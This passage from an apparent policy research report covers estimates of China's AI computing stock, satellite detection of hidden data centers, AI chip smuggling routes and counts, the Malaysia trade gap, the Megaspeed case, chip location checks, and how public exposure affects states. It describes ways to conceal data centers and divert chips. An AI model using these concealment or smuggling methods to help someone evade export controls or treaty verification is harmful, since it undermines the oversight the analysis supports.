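| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **Total inside China** | **About 1.82 million** | – |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China is within 5 percent of the official figure. The close match is partly luck, given the ranges, and the ministry may not count smuggled chips. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total would be about 1.36 million H100e, some 540,000 below the official figure. Timing could explain part of that gap, since ChinaTalk counted 650,000 Ascend 910Cs and Epoch AI's later estimate is 907,000. Western estimates could be missing several hundred thousand H100e, but the official figure is no evidence that China's stock is thousands of times larger than those estimates.

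The official figures also call for some caution. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives a total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, and *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026) gives 1,590 at the end of the year. That would mean China added about 811,000 H100e in six months, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for everything Chinese chipmakers had ever sold. The June figure came from the industry ministry and the December one from the National Data Administration, so a difference in what they counted may explain much of the jump.

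It's also unclear whether the total includes chips overseas. An older count, in CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, excluded even Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. If the ministry uses similar boundaries, its figure leaves out the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

Local figures can also be compared with Epoch AI's site estimates. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot's total computing capacity passed 125,000 petaflops during the five-year plan that ended in 2025, and that 96 percent of it was for AI. If these are 16-bit figures, the AI share equals about 121,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks only Building 1 at Horinger was running by then, with 19,000 H100e. Both figures could be right if other operators had most of the city's chips, but they don't confirm each other.

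### Heat, power and people

Chinese officials announced Horinger, and Huawei has not tried to disguise it. To hide a data center, a state would have to keep outsiders from finding the building, recognizing it as a data center or learning its use. Satellites already photograph nearly all land, so a large building is hard to keep out of the images. Recognizing the building as a data center is harder than finding it. The North zone at Horinger has almost the same buildings as the other two zones, and the researchers could tell the zones apart only by their cooling equipment.

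The main argument that a large data center would be recognized is that its operator must remove so much heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 to 200 MW for a cluster of that capacity because it includes more networking equipment and allows for newer, denser hardware. A centrifuge plant needs far less power, which is one reason a site like Kangson is so hard to identify from outside.

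A large site also takes a long time to build and many people to run. At Horinger, buildings have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work. Once a cluster is running, it needs constant repairs. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run in which 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can handle some of these, but faulty cables and optical parts often need someone to replace or clean them.

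Builders, suppliers and staff can all reveal a data center's existence. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg about a data center of roughly 1 GW for the AI company DeepSeek in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, more than a year before it was likely to open, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek had not confirmed the order for the data center's chips.

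A state could weaken these traces by dividing the chips among smaller sites. The total heat would be the same, but each site would have less to remove and would look more like an ordinary building. Training one model across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, though researchers are developing methods that need less. A state could also put a data center inside an existing factory. This would require less visible construction, and the power use might look normal for heavy industry.

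Putting a data center underground would hide the building but not its need for power and cooling. Scher and Thiergart warn that the methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from anything else below ground. They also think a state could generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The power line can be hidden too, as Iraq showed by burying the cable to Tarmiya.

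Teague and colleagues examined whether 100,000 H100e could be put on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe obstacle. An operating site would often be hard to detect from its heat or noise. Construction would be much easier to detect, because it would depend on specialized shipyards and a few dozen cable-laying ships, which can be tracked. They think an underwater site is less likely than an underground one or one disguised as a factory.

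### How small a site satellites can recognize

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates how detection gets harder as a site gets smaller, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Could an analyst recognize it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building of this size | Usually |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much less often |
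| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not from the outside |

Cooling towers can help reveal a data center because few small buildings have them. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square meters, so a row of cooling towers beside it would stand out. Packaged air conditioners would be less conspicuous, since 43 percent of all US commercial buildings have them.

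The 10 MW limit comes mainly from one test by Joshua Clymer of a program that recognizes data centers. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample was small, and recognizing data centers in a test set is easier than searching a country for them. In a hypothetical example, if a program wrongly flagged only 1 percent of 50,000 large industrial buildings, analysts would have to check 500 false alarms to find one hidden site.

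The Chinese facilities that Everlyn and colleagues mapped average roughly 24 MW, which suggests that China may have several hundred data centers above 10 MW. An undeclared AI site would be easy to find and to recognize as a data center, but among so many legitimate ones it could pass as ordinary.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if a state is deliberately concealing sites, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. It acknowledges that this part of the analysis is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

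Several proposed agreements would regulate much smaller clusters than satellites can reliably recognize. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require licenses from about 1,000 H100s and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, from about 100. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If 1,000 H100s ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, they would reach that limit in:

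10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site of about 1 MW could therefore break the proposed ban within a month, and from above it would look much like any small commercial building.

### Inspections and the chips already sold

Verification studies use other evidence besides satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining satellite and infrared images with social media posts, news reports and suppliers' records, and then inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors would also check the designs of declared data centers for hidden rooms, much as the IAEA checks the designs of nuclear plants. Electricity records could reveal a large constant load, but a state hiding a data center would be unlikely to share them.

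Inspections would also help establish what a data center is used for. Huawei's documents indicate that the servers at Horinger are designed mainly for training and running large models, but nothing visible from outside shows which model is running or for whom. To verify an agreement that banned only certain training runs, inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, even at known sites.

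Chip sales can put a rough limit on the size of a hidden stock. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million could be traced to a particular company. By the paper's reckoning, many of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000. The true limit could be higher, because a company with a known stock could put some of it in an undeclared building.

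If governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden data centers only once, when an agreement began. Otherwise, new chips could keep reaching sites they hadn't found.

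## Tracking AI chips across borders

Researchers outside government track AI chips by comparing customs records, reading shipping documents and tenders, and adding up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. They can't follow each chip from the factory to a data center. They mainly want to know how many American-designed chips have reached China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through the end of 2025, but the true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that.

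### What the US rules forbid

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, and the US government restricted those a year later. Nvidia's next design for China, the much weaker H20, sold in large numbers until the US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

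The United States has since loosened its rules to allow licensed exports to China of certain stronger chips, mostly Nvidia's H200, so an H200 in a Chinese data center is no longer enough to prove smuggling. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the change could allow up to a million chips to be exported, though sellers must certify that the exports won't reduce the supply for American customers.

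The rules have become stricter for other transactions. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, extended the controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American-owned company.

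The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. For an H100 working with 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A cluster that small would draw less than a megawatt and be very hard to recognize from above, so officials will have to enforce the limit through customer records.

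### How chips are diverted

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main routes for smuggling chips into China. In one, shell companies in third countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, which gives them a believable reason to order thousands of chips directly from server makers, and then send some of them on to China. Disguising a shipment can be as simple as labeling it as tea or toys.

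Selling the chips is legal in China, so brokers there can advertise them. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They called the data "patchy and likely unreliable," and several sellers may have been advertising the same servers. One broker handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

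### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis that Epoch AI published in September 2026, compared the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports:

$3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs, which might stop the shipment, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. The servers would then appear in China's records but be missing from Malaysia's or listed there as something else.

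Honest trade can also produce a gap:

- **Freight and insurance.** Importing countries usually include these costs in the value of the goods, and exporting countries usually don't. Even if they added 10 percent, that would explain only $0.06 billion.
- **Timing.** Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a delay of a few weeks would explain little.
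- **Third ports.** Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who sells it to China, China may record a Malaysian import and Malaysia an export to Singapore.
- **Customs codes.** Nvidia classifies complete servers under code 8471.50 and separate accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware. If the exporter and importer choose different codes, the server will be missing from one side of the comparison.

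Of these explanations, third ports could explain the largest share of the gap, because Malaysia makes servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor, near Singapore, since 2023, and that the American server maker Supermicro can ship up to 5,000 racks a month from its plant there. A researcher could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap.

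Some of the trade may also have been legal. Chinese companies could buy H20 servers without a special license until April 2025, and the customs codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary computers. Juniewicz describes the gap only as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, and the evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim.

Enough chips were entering Malaysia to supply such a trade. It imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese figures in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But Malaysia was also building many data centers that needed chips.

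The size of the gap can be converted into chips by borrowing prices from a US criminal case, in which Epoch AI counts servers worth $2.5 billion as about 141,000 H100e:

3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

Chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If Chinese importers declared those higher prices, the figure falls to between 90,000 and 120,000. So even if the entire gap were smuggled chips, it would account for only 14 to 27 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate. The rest would have had to take other routes or be shipped under other descriptions.

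### Customs totals for the whole world

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database that uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to work out where the world's AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about 9 percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI.

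Customs totals are useful for showing large differences, like the one between the United States and China, but are less reliable for a country that chips pass through. If a chip enters Malaysia legally and is smuggled out, it will appear to still be there because Malaysia's export records won't include it.

Chip statistics can be misleading even when nobody is smuggling. The United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips, far less than its use would require, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Many chips arrive inside finished products, which customs officers record under other codes. The UN's trade figures also treat Hong Kong as separate from China, so a chip shipped through Hong Kong to the mainland counts as an export twice.

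A chip's location also doesn't show who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States is nearly the same, but these companies have data centers abroad, and other owners have chips in the United States.

### Shipments, tenders and advertisements

Records of individual shipments can sometimes identify a buyer, which national totals can't. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, had earlier used trade records to find six shipments worth $642,060. One trail ran through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies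 in China, and the shared name suggests that the two companies are connected.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. The records are good evidence that the chips were for sale in China, but not of when they entered the country. Some older models were legal to export there until October 2022.

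These totals are tiny compared with the Malaysian gap, with the 50 shipments worth about 0.4 percent of it. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and its university search covered only six months, so it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade. But unlike a difference between two national totals, a named seller, buyer and chip model give investigators specific details to check.

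Some sellers advertise openly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes an October 2026 Telegram post in which a Chinese reseller, Runli Tech, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to the post, the servers were in Malaysia and the company planned to ship them to Hong Kong and then to Russia. The company listed another B300 server as having eight chips, and at that number the 80 servers would contain 640. The post doesn't prove that Runli Tech had the servers, but trade records show that it had shipped semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the previous three years. The company declined to comment.

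### Counting Megaspeed's processors

The largest discrepancy at a single company involves Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The difference is:

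136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors

At the average import price of about $34,000, those processors would be worth $1.7 billion.

The missing processors could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. Megaspeed could have resold some legally, or the two counts may cover different dates. Open sources offer limited help in choosing between these explanations, because the count of 86,000 came from Nvidia and no outsider can repeat it. C4ADS studied Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. That might justify investigating the company, but it doesn't show where its processors went.

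The US government revealed in November 2026 that its officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The disclosure came during a scandal involving Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, and Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations connected with server purchases.

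Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" (The National, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation*, 2026). It called the claims in news reports "not supported by verifiable evidence" and hired outside lawyers to investigate them (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe*, 2026). It has also promised to cooperate with the US investigation (AP, *Megaspeed, firm central to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's scandal, pledges to cooperate*).

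### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity smugglers took into China through 2025. It makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of the market for them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The smallest involved a college student with six chips. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89 percent of the total.

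In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accused several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to another company, which passed them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025, but alleges that "most" of the servers the other company ordered ended up there. Authorities have arrested a Supermicro executive, but the charges had not been proved when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

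Epoch AI allowed for these doubts. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors. It also applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting. Then it scaled up the result to include smuggling that nobody had noticed:

total smuggled = amount in known cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

No one knows what share of AI chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI chose a median estimate of about 25 percent, partly because studies have found detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals.

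The report gives two different 90 percent ranges for this rate. The main text has 10 to 80 percent, and a note has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The model probably used the range in the note. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the model, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of such a range:

√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245

√(0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.283

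Only the note's range produces the stated median.

The choice of detection rate has an enormous effect. Epoch AI's median on the diversion side is about 530,000 H100e. Working backward, that implies roughly 130,000 H100e from known cases after the discounts (530,000 × 0.245). Holding that amount fixed gives:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million H100e |
| 24.5% | 530,000 H100e |
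| 60% | About 220,000 H100e |
| 80% | About 160,000 H100e |

The total changes by a factor of six between 10 and 60 percent, but by a factor of only 1.5 across Epoch AI's range for the accuracy of reporting, 61 to 94 percent. More documents about the known cases would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

The median also implies that about 400,000 H100e went undetected, nearly three times the full amount in the Supermicro case. Investigators have missed either several schemes of that size or many small ones that add up to the same amount. Detection rates for tax evasion can't show which is more likely.

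**Resale.** For the market inside China, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It drew on newspaper investigations, including one by The Wall Street Journal that found more than 70 distributors and one by The New York Times that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, since some companies arrange their own supply. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

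75 sellers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full simulation also accounts for a few very large sellers, which raise the total. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the H20 ban in 2025.

| | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion side | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale side | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

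Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results, with more weight on diversion. The combined interval has a higher lower bound than either estimate alone, mostly because the averaging assumes that the two estimates' errors are unlikely to be large in the same direction. But both estimates rely partly on the same news reports, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China may have been the ones in the Supermicro case. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider, especially at the low end.

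By this estimate, smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000. More than half of the growth in H100e came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Two earlier estimates

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

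| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | Used CNAS's figure | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000, by Epoch AI's reckoning | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 660,000 |

Each median falls well within the others' ranges, but this is weak evidence for any of the estimates because they share sources. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, Epoch AI based much of its resale model on that work, and all three rely on many of the same news stories. ChinaTalk also counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent, although CNAS had assumed about a third were older, weaker A100s.

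One new case can change these estimates considerably. Before the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. Adding the case raised the median by 30 percent, to 312,000. The discovery of another scheme as large would probably raise the estimates again.

It is also uncertain how much of this computing capacity Chinese companies can use. Nvidia wouldn't repair large clusters of smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how well other engineers could repair them.

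### Computing that crosses no border

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing any. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on servers there, planning to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Customs records would accurately show the chips arriving in Malaysia and staying there, but not who used them.

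Renting of this kind may give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimates the rented total at about one million H100 equivalents, well above both its own and Epoch AI's estimates for smuggled chips, which exclude rented computing. The rental estimate is one of the least certain in the field. Its biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor that involves Oracle and ByteDance, and it includes a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing goes to Chinese companies, and none would answer.

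Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so most of this computing was probably not a violation. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Data centers that already provide significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions."

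Import records also leave out chips made in China, which by ChinaTalk's count provide about twice as much computing capacity as smuggled ones. An analyst using only trade data would therefore miss China's two largest sources of computing capacity.

### Malaysia's permits and location checks

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance (Szkutak, 2025, *Malaysia will require trade permits for U.S. AI chips*).

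Customs officers have since caught at least two large shipments at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit and declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they stopped another 30, worth about $12 million and described in the paperwork as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). False descriptions like these could create a gap in mirror data. But officials have not named the October shipment's chipmaker, country of origin or destination, so it isn't publicly known whether those servers were going to China (Popular AI, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*, 2026).

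If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, customs officers stopped about 800 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 into China in 2025. This rough comparison suggests that inspections at one airport stop only a small part of the trade, unless the permit rule also deters smugglers.

Malaysia is now working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Banking executives reported that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled while the industry waited for new American controls.

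Some American researchers and lawmakers want AI chips to report their location. In 2025, CNAS recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS make periodic proof a condition for importing chips. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. According to Bot Mutiny, Representative Bill Foster has said that Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking.

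One proposed way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have traveled more than about 1,000 kilometers each way, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer shows much less, since network congestion can also cause delays, and a chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off or smuggled.

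Location checks would greatly reduce the guesswork about detection rates, at least for chips that have the software. Outside researchers would benefit only if Nvidia or the government published the results. The checks also wouldn't expose illegal renting, because they would correctly show a chip in Johor as being in Malaysia no matter who was using it.

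## Whether public exposure changes what states do

Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after reports of smuggling, but Washington was also pressing it to act, so it is hard to say how much the publicity contributed. The same problem arises in most cases where outsiders expose what a state meant to hide. There are good reasons to think exposure affects other governments, courts and voters. The evidence that it makes the exposed state stop is much weaker, and few people have studied the question. In *Grounding the view from nowhere*, a dissertation on human rights groups' use of satellites, Walker (2021) describes a "significant" gap in knowledge about the technology's effect on advocacy.

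### Six ways to respond

A state whose secret has become public can respond in at least six ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Stop | Sri Lanka let about 300,000 civilians leave closed camps after a campaign that used satellite images |
| Admit and justify | China defended the Xinjiang camps as vocational centers |
| Deny | Russia rejected the evidence about flight MH17 |
| Hide better | Russia banned smartphones for soldiers on duty |
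| Restrict information | The United States asked companies to withhold images during the Iran war |
| Display the activity as a signal | China may have wanted foreign governments to see its silo fields |

States often combine these responses. China denied the camps, then justified them, then closed many of them while it built prisons. The exposure was a success if measured by the number of camps closed, but it might not have been if measured by the number of people detained. Clear cases of exposure ending an activity are rare, and they are easier to find among companies. xAI removed gas turbines in Memphis after photographs and public complaints, but a company that needs local permits is easier to pressure than a government.

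Exposure can matter even if the exposed state changes nothing, because other countries may respond by imposing sanctions, building weapons or opening negotiations. CNAS credits commercial images with helping to rally public support for Ukraine and informing Ukrainian military planning, though the images had not stopped Russia from invading. Sanctions on companies that supply Russia's weapons makers have had a more limited effect, because the makers often find new suppliers.

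### Images and public opinion

Exposure could change policy by changing what voters think. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) tested the effect on opinion with survey experiments that randomly assigned people different information and compared their answers. Commercial satellite images shifted respondents' opinions. The images strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what they showed.

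A government that makes a claim about a foreign threat therefore has to consider whether a private analyst will confirm or contradict it. But a survey can't show whether an opinion would last through a real crisis or a leader would act on it. Leaders who face competitive elections have more reason to care about public opinion, so the experiments are probably a better guide to how a democracy would react to another country's secret than to how China would react to the exposure of its own.

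In Good Authority, the same two researchers suggest that some governments may give up covert operations they expect outsiders to discover. If so, the largest effect of satellite imagery could be to deter such operations.

### When publicity weakens a rule

Most research on international rules treats publicity as helpful because it lets governments punish violators and reassures compliant governments that they will hear about cheating. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) review studies of "naming and shaming," the public condemnation of states that violate human rights. These studies typically find that it pushes states toward compliance. Carnegie and Carson cite a 2008 study by Emilie Hafner-Burton as an exception, and also cite work in which shaming provoked a backlash inside the condemned country.

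Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can also cause new violations. A state that learns how many others break a rule may decide that breaking it would do little harm to its reputation, which they call the pessimism mechanism. Research on tax reporting and alcohol use has found a similar effect among individuals. Under the threat mechanism, a state that learns of a rival's weapons program arms to protect itself. They note that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, so this mechanism is more relevant to missile silos than to detention camps.

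Their formal model has three states. State A may secretly violate a rule, and an enforcer finds out and decides whether to reveal it. If the enforcer does, A can back down or accept punishment. State B, which knows only what the enforcer has revealed, then decides whether to violate the rule too. The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and hiding a violation has a small cost because the concealment may come out later. In simplified form:

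enforcer's payoff = value of each complying state × number complying − cost of hiding

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each complying state is worth 10 to the enforcer and hiding costs 1:

| | A would back down if exposed | A would not back down |
|---|---|---|
| B would comply anyway | Reveal: 20; hide: 9 | Reveal: 10; hide: 9 |
| B would violate if it learned that A was still violating | Reveal: 20; hide: 9 | Reveal: 0; hide: 9 |

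The enforcer does better by revealing a violation, except when exposure would not stop the violator and would lead another state to follow its example. In that case, hiding the violation is better.

Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with declassified US documents about states that secretly pursued nuclear weapons after the late 1960s. For each state, they recorded whether American officials thought it would back down and how many other countries the officials expected to build weapons in response. The United States hid what it knew when officials thought a program was irreversible and likely to lead other countries to build weapons. Otherwise it shared the information to reassure other states and organize punishment. The documents are good evidence of what officials feared, but they can't show that publicity would have caused other countries to build weapons.

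Open-source researchers can take away the enforcer's choice to conceal a violation. In the one case where the enforcer gains by hiding it, publication would reduce its payoff from 9 to 0. But the researchers' work could also help, because in the model, states that know an enforcer conceals some violations may suspect hidden ones even where there are none. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organization, might reduce this suspicion. Independent researchers could partly fill that role for large silos, but their failure to find a centrifuge plant would not reassure anyone that none exists.

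### Verification that reveals targets

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring an arms agreement must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens a state's security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states will keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. Information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Vaynman.

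The American MX plan would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. If inspectors had learned which shelters held the missiles, and the missiles had stayed there, the Soviet Union would have had to target only those 200 shelters. Inspectors could safely confirm the total number of missiles only if they did not reveal where the missiles were.

Commercial images of China's silo fields usually don't show which silos are loaded, so they add little to the danger of an attack, but they also couldn't be used to verify a limit on missiles.

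In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to limit valuable civilian uses. A treaty on missile silos avoids most of this problem because silos have few civilian uses.

### Twelve villages in Darfur

The best-known attempt to deter violence with satellite images began in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government forces and allied militias had been burning villages since 2003. In June 2007 Amnesty International USA launched Eyes on Darfur, a website with regularly updated images of 12 villages. According to WBFO's *Sudan's At-Risk Villages Get Help from Satellites* (2007), researchers chose villages that were close to important resources such as water or had received threats. Amnesty hoped to prevent attacks and build pressure on President Omar al-Bashir to admit peacekeepers.

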